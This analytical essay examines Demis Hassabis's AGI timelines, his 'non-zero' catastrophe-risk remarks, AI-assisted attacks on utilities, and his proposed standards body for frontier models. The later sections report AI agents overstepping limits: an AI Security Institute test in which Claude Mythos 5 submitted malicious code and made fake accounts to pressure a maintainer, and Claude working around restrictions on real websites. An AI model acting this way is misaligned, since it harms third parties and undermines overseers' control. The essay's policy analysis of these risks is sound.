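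In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have meant newer models than those in the October report, or used the term loosely for what Hassabis calls soft self-improvement. A laboratory can also release models more often without improving them any faster. The October report is more useful because it gives measurements, and they do not show the acceleration that would justify shortening a forecast by years.

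### The Einstein test

Reports of Hassabis's Einstein test give different cut-off years because he has used two. In his July 2025 conversation with Fridman, according to the transcript, the cut-off was 1900 and the system would have to come up with both special and general relativity. At the India summit, he proposed training a system "only on knowledge available up to 1911", according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. In this version, which Kanchwala also describes, the system would have to come up with only general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

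The later cut-off makes the test easier. By 1911 special relativity was six years old, and Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally and that gravity bends light. A system with those papers would start with the problem already identified. With a cut-off of 1900, it would have to discover that something was wrong with the accepted ideas of space and time, which is much closer to the invention that Hassabis says he is looking for. He told the audience in India that his definition of AGI had never changed, which may be true even though his favourite test had become easier.

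The test would also be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so a system might fail for lack of training data. It might also succeed because that data accidentally included a later edition with a modern editor's notes.

Other executives define AGI less strictly, so they think it is closer or already here. Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman wished everyone could agree that AGI had already gone "whooshing" by and that the next goal was superintelligence. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and objected to turning AGI into a marketing term. In April 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the field was 80 percent of the way to AGI, according to Anghami's *Demis Hassabis on Building DeepMind, AlphaFold, and the Final Stretch to AGI*. Kantrowitz suggested that a system able to do everything on Hassabis's list would already be superintelligent.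 Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done each of these things. But Kantrowitz had a point, since nobody has been Einstein, Mozart and an elite athlete at once.

### Is AGI always a few years away?

Sceptics of such forecasts argue that if experts say every year that AGI is five years off, the number reflects their hopes, or how far ahead investors are willing to look, and is no evidence about AGI. Such a forecast is also never proved wrong, because the forecaster replaces it before its date arrives.

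Hassabis's record only partly supports the objection. In January 2025 the middle of his range was four years away. If he had kept to that horizon, the middle would have been October 2030 when he spoke to the Wall Street Journal, but it was about a year and a half earlier. For most of 2025 he did fit the sceptics' description, and his date moved later even faster than they would expect, but in 2026 he reversed all of that.

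Apart from his 2015 forecast of "many decades", Hassabis's statements are mostly compatible with AGI arriving near 2030, and the number of years he gives has shrunk as that date approached. He told Stebbings that his 2010 estimate of 20 years came from extrapolating growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and that it was still "pretty much on track".

A forecast that barely changes can also be a problem. At Stanford, Hassabis said that the success of Transformers at learning language was probably the only scientific surprise he had had in the past 15 years. That success changed the whole field, yet his estimate in 2026 was close to the one from 2010. His original extrapolation may have been very good, or he may return to 2030 because he started with that date. The October forecast is some evidence against the second explanation, since its whole range falls before 2030. It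 is his first forecast since January 2025 with a range that ends before 2030, and it will be wrong if AGI has not arrived by October 2029.

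## The warnings: "non-zero" odds of catastrophe, and attacks on energy and water

Alongside the forecast, Hassabis warned Allen that AI might cause a catastrophe, though he would not say how likely that was, and that attacks on energy and water systems had more or less begun. The second claim is easier to check because it concerns the present.

### What "non-zero" referred to

AI researchers use "p(doom)" for the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe, often human extinction. According to TeamDay, Hassabis told Allen that his was "non-zero" and that precise percentages were nonsense because nobody knows. He added, by the same account, that any risk above zero was reason enough to devote significant resources to it. A blog post, *Demis Hassabis warns about AI* (2025), gives much the same account.

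The Russian state broadcaster RT reported the remark more narrowly. In *'Catastrophic outcomes' could accompany rise of advanced AI* (2025), "non-zero" is the chance that advanced systems could "jump the guardrail", or escape the limits people set for them, which leaves out people who use AI to do harm. The wider reading is more likely, since two of the three accounts support it and it matches what Hassabis had said before when asked directly. RT may have joined two neighbouring remarks, because in the blog post his warning that agents may depart from their instructions comes just after "not zero".

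By then he had been declining to give a number for almost two years. In February 2024 he told the podcast Hard Fork that it was nonsense to put a probability on the risk when Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of the field, disagreed about it so completely. He was sure only that the risk was not zero, and he hoped to have a better answer in five years, or early 2029. According to his October 2026 forecast, AGI could already exist by then.

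In July 2025 he went slightly further on the Lex Fridman Podcast, calling the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" and saying he wanted about ten times more research on it. "I don't have a P-Doom number," he said, because a number would imply precision that nobody has. When Fridman asked whether he worried more about people misusing AI or about AI itself, Hassabis said both were equally important but would play out over different timescales. Misuse needs only a capable tool and a bad actor, while loss of control, in which AI systems depart from their instructions, becomes more of a problem as systems grow more autonomous.

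### What follows from a risk above zero

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion could also call it "non-zero" and see no reason to spend anything on it. Hassabis's conclusion that the risk deserves significant resources depends on the stronger claim he made to Fridman, that it is "non-negligible".

Suppose a catastrophe would kall all eight billion people alive, and $10 billion of safety research would remove one hundredth of the risk, whatever its size. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the expected deaths are eight million, and the research saves 80,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected deaths are 800 million, and the cost falls to $1,250 per life. American regulators routinely accept costs of more than $10 million to prevent one death. The research is well worth funding in both cases, so Hassabis is right that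 nobody needs an exact figure to justify it.

The figure matters much more for a decision to slow down. Hassabis expects AGI to help cure diseases, so people would also die because of a delay. Suppose a one-year delay led to five million such deaths, but gave researchers time to remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 10 percent, the delay saves 80 million expected lives and is clearly worth it. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it saves only 800,000 and does more harm than good. The break-even point is a risk of about 0.6 percent. These inputs are only illustrative, and other ones would move the break-even point a long way. But we can't tell from "non-zero" whether Hassabis thinks the risk is above or below it.

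He also doesn't apply his reason for refusing consistently. He has given even odds of AGI by 2030, and even odds that a breakthrough is still missing, though experts disagree about both. He could reply that an AGI forecast can draw on trends in computing power, while an AI catastrophe has no precedent and its likelihood depends on what people do to prevent it. That seems a good reason to give a wide range, such as 1 to 20 percent, but not a good reason to refuse an estimate.

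A more practical reason may be that any number from the head of Google's AI laboratory would make headlines. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also gave no number in August 2026. "It's not zero," she said, and anything beyond that was "just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

### The dispute over p(doom) in September 2026

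A month later, the public learned that other researchers did give numbers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took this for a communications blunder or marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. But prominent people had been giving similar figures for years. Hinton had estimated 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk up to 20 percent, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 25 percent.

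These figures measure different things. Hubinger meant extinction within ten years, while Hinton's estimate, according to Royle, covers three decades. Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Axios adds that people inside a laboratory can use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders compare it to a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. Both points support Hassabis's complaint about false precision.

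However, Hubinger's figure showed how worried he was, but "non-zero" doesn't show how worried Hassabis is. Someone can also be informative without giving a percentage, by saying what would make them less worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, did this when he wrote that if companies build superintelligence without "more robust alignment", he expects people to lose control of it permanently. Hassabis has given no comparable condition.

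### Would customers reward safe suppliers?

Hassabis also gave Allen a reason for optimism. He argued that businesses will demand guarantees before they let an agent handle their work, and that a developer whose model gets out of control will lose those customers. The market should therefore reward the most responsible developers.

This is plausible when the harm falls on the customer. A bank that buys an agent will care a lot about whether it leaks the bank's data or sends money to the wrong account. But the bank loses nothing if a criminal uses the same model to attack a water company in another country, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model that prevents this. Customers also judge suppliers by experience, which is a poor guide to a disaster that has never happened. Some customers are themselves criminals, who prefer models with fewer safeguards.

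Hassabis himself said in February 2025, however, that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more its development turns into a race (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). At Stanford in 2026 he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and called for "smart regulation", as McDowell reports. If customers reliably rewarded safety, competition would push laboratories to make AI safer. The law could bring commercial incentives closer to safety by making developers pay for harm to third parties, but that would be regulation, not the market working on its own.

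### The claim about energy and water

Hassabis also warned of cyberattacks on energy and water infrastructure. "That's probably almost already happening now," he said, "maybe not with very sophisticated AI yet". He called this the "most obvious vulnerable vector" and gave it as one reason Google concentrated on cybersecurity, according to Axios. Google sells security services, which gives it good information about the threat and a commercial interest in the warning.

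"Probably almost already" leaves open whether attackers were using simple AI against utilities or were only about to. The harm also depends on which systems they attack. A utility has an office network for email and billing, and separate control systems that run its pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An intrusion into the office network can expose customers' data and cost the company a lot of money without interrupting service. An attack on the control systems can cut off supply or damage equipment.

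Hackers had attacked both energy and water systems before December 2025, with no known help from AI. In 2021 criminals attacked the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. American Water, a large utility, took its billing system offline after an intrusion in 2024 but said its water operations were unaffected. Attacks on control systems are rarer. Hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015. In 2023 a group that the US government linked to Iran took over a controller at a small Pennsylvania water utility, whose staff switched to manual operation. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for about four hours. Norway's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

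There was also good evidence by then that hackers were using AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The group had succeeded in a small number of cases. The aim was espionage, and the targets Anthropic listed were technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Google reported the same month that some malicious programs now used a language model while running. Several were experimental, but Russian state hackers had used one against Ukraine.

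Hassabis was therefore combining two well-documented trends. Neither report described an attack on a power or water plant, so he was right to say "almost". He was also right to doubt how sophisticated the AI was.

In the closest public case since then, the security company Gambit reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to break into a series of Mexican public bodies, starting in December 2025, the month of the interview. Gambit said the targets included the water utility of the city of Monterrey. The reported loss was data. No official body is known to have found, in 2025 or since, that anyone has used AI to disrupt energy or water supplies. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because utilities seldom publish details of an attack, and investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a model planned it.

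### Mythos and the agent incidents of 2026

Much of the alarm in 2026 was about what new models could do, whether or not criminals had used them yet. Anthropic's Mythos, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, caught businesses and governments unprepared. Hassabis told Axios in May that it was "probably a good warning shot across the bow" and that safety work had to speed up. In June the Trump administration froze Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted (Axios).

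In other incidents, agents did things nobody had asked for. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

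These incidents are evidence for Hassabis's other concern, loss of control, but do not confirm his claim about energy and water. They do make an accident at a utility easier to imagine. If an agent managing a pumping station worked around a restriction, which would be a nuisance on a website, it could cause real harm without any attacker.

### A standards body for frontier models

In July 2026 Hassabis told Axios that current cyber risks were "warning shots". He said that within 18 months the same capabilities, and far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be present in open-source models, which anyone can download and no government can recall. The 18 months end in January 2028, well before the start of the AGI window he gave in October. He also expected risks from the major laboratories' own future models.

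He set out the plan in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which opens by calling this "a pivotal moment in human history". He wanted the United States to create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokers under the oversight of a government agency. Independent members would hold most of the seats on its board. It would decide which models count as "frontier", using benchmarks that it would keep updating, and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests related to national security. The essay also looks ahead to safeguards for "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*

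Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Fortune (2026) instead gives the period as at least 30 days. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to be deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of the year.

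Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the day the agency opened (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Whether to start with a voluntary stage depends partly on how much time is left. A voluntary stage lets testers find out which tests work before the law depends on them, but the companies that most need checking can decline to take part.

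Even the compulsory version has gaps. It applies only when a model is released, so a company could use a dangerous model internally, perhaps to build the next one, without submitting it. It also governs access to the American market, but the open models Hassabis worries about can come from any country and spread by download. In February 2025 he said that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them.

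### Dublin, and the wrong kind of regulation

Hassabis gave his most urgent warning at a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026. He called the year's AI hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said today's systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He also warned that AI agents could cause "serious incidents" within one or two years if companies and governments did not take proper measures, according to an AFP report in CR Hoy, *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026).

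In December 2025 his example had been people attacking utilities. In Dublin he talked about agents, and this time gave a period, ending in October 2028. It will still be difficult to say whether he was right, because he did not define "serious" and can credit the precautions if nothing happens.

At the same summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for new laws and for "safety brakes" that would let people slow or shut down an AI system, especially one controlling critical infrastructure. Hassabis was more guarded and spoke of balancing regulation of AI with seizing its opportunities (The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, 2026). He also said in October that the wrong regulation would be worse than none. That is an odd point to stress if serious incidents may be a year away.

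His July plan suggests how he might reconcile the two. A compulsory test that misses the real dangers could give a bad model official approval, so it makes sense to try tests out before making them compulsory. He also had a recent example of bad regulation in the sudden freeze on Mythos and Fable, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call" that showed the need for something sturdier than improvised orders.

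But his own dates may not leave enough time for this defence. If the most dangerous capabilities could reach open models by January 2028, a standards body that started work at the end of 2026 would have about a year to develop its tests, prove them and make them compulsory. Whether a flawed rule in 2027 would be worse than no rule also depends on how likely a catastrophe is without a rule. It may well be better to wait for a good rule if the chance is 0.1 percent, but even a clumsy rule could be worth having if it is 10 percent. Hassabis has not said which figure is closer to his view.
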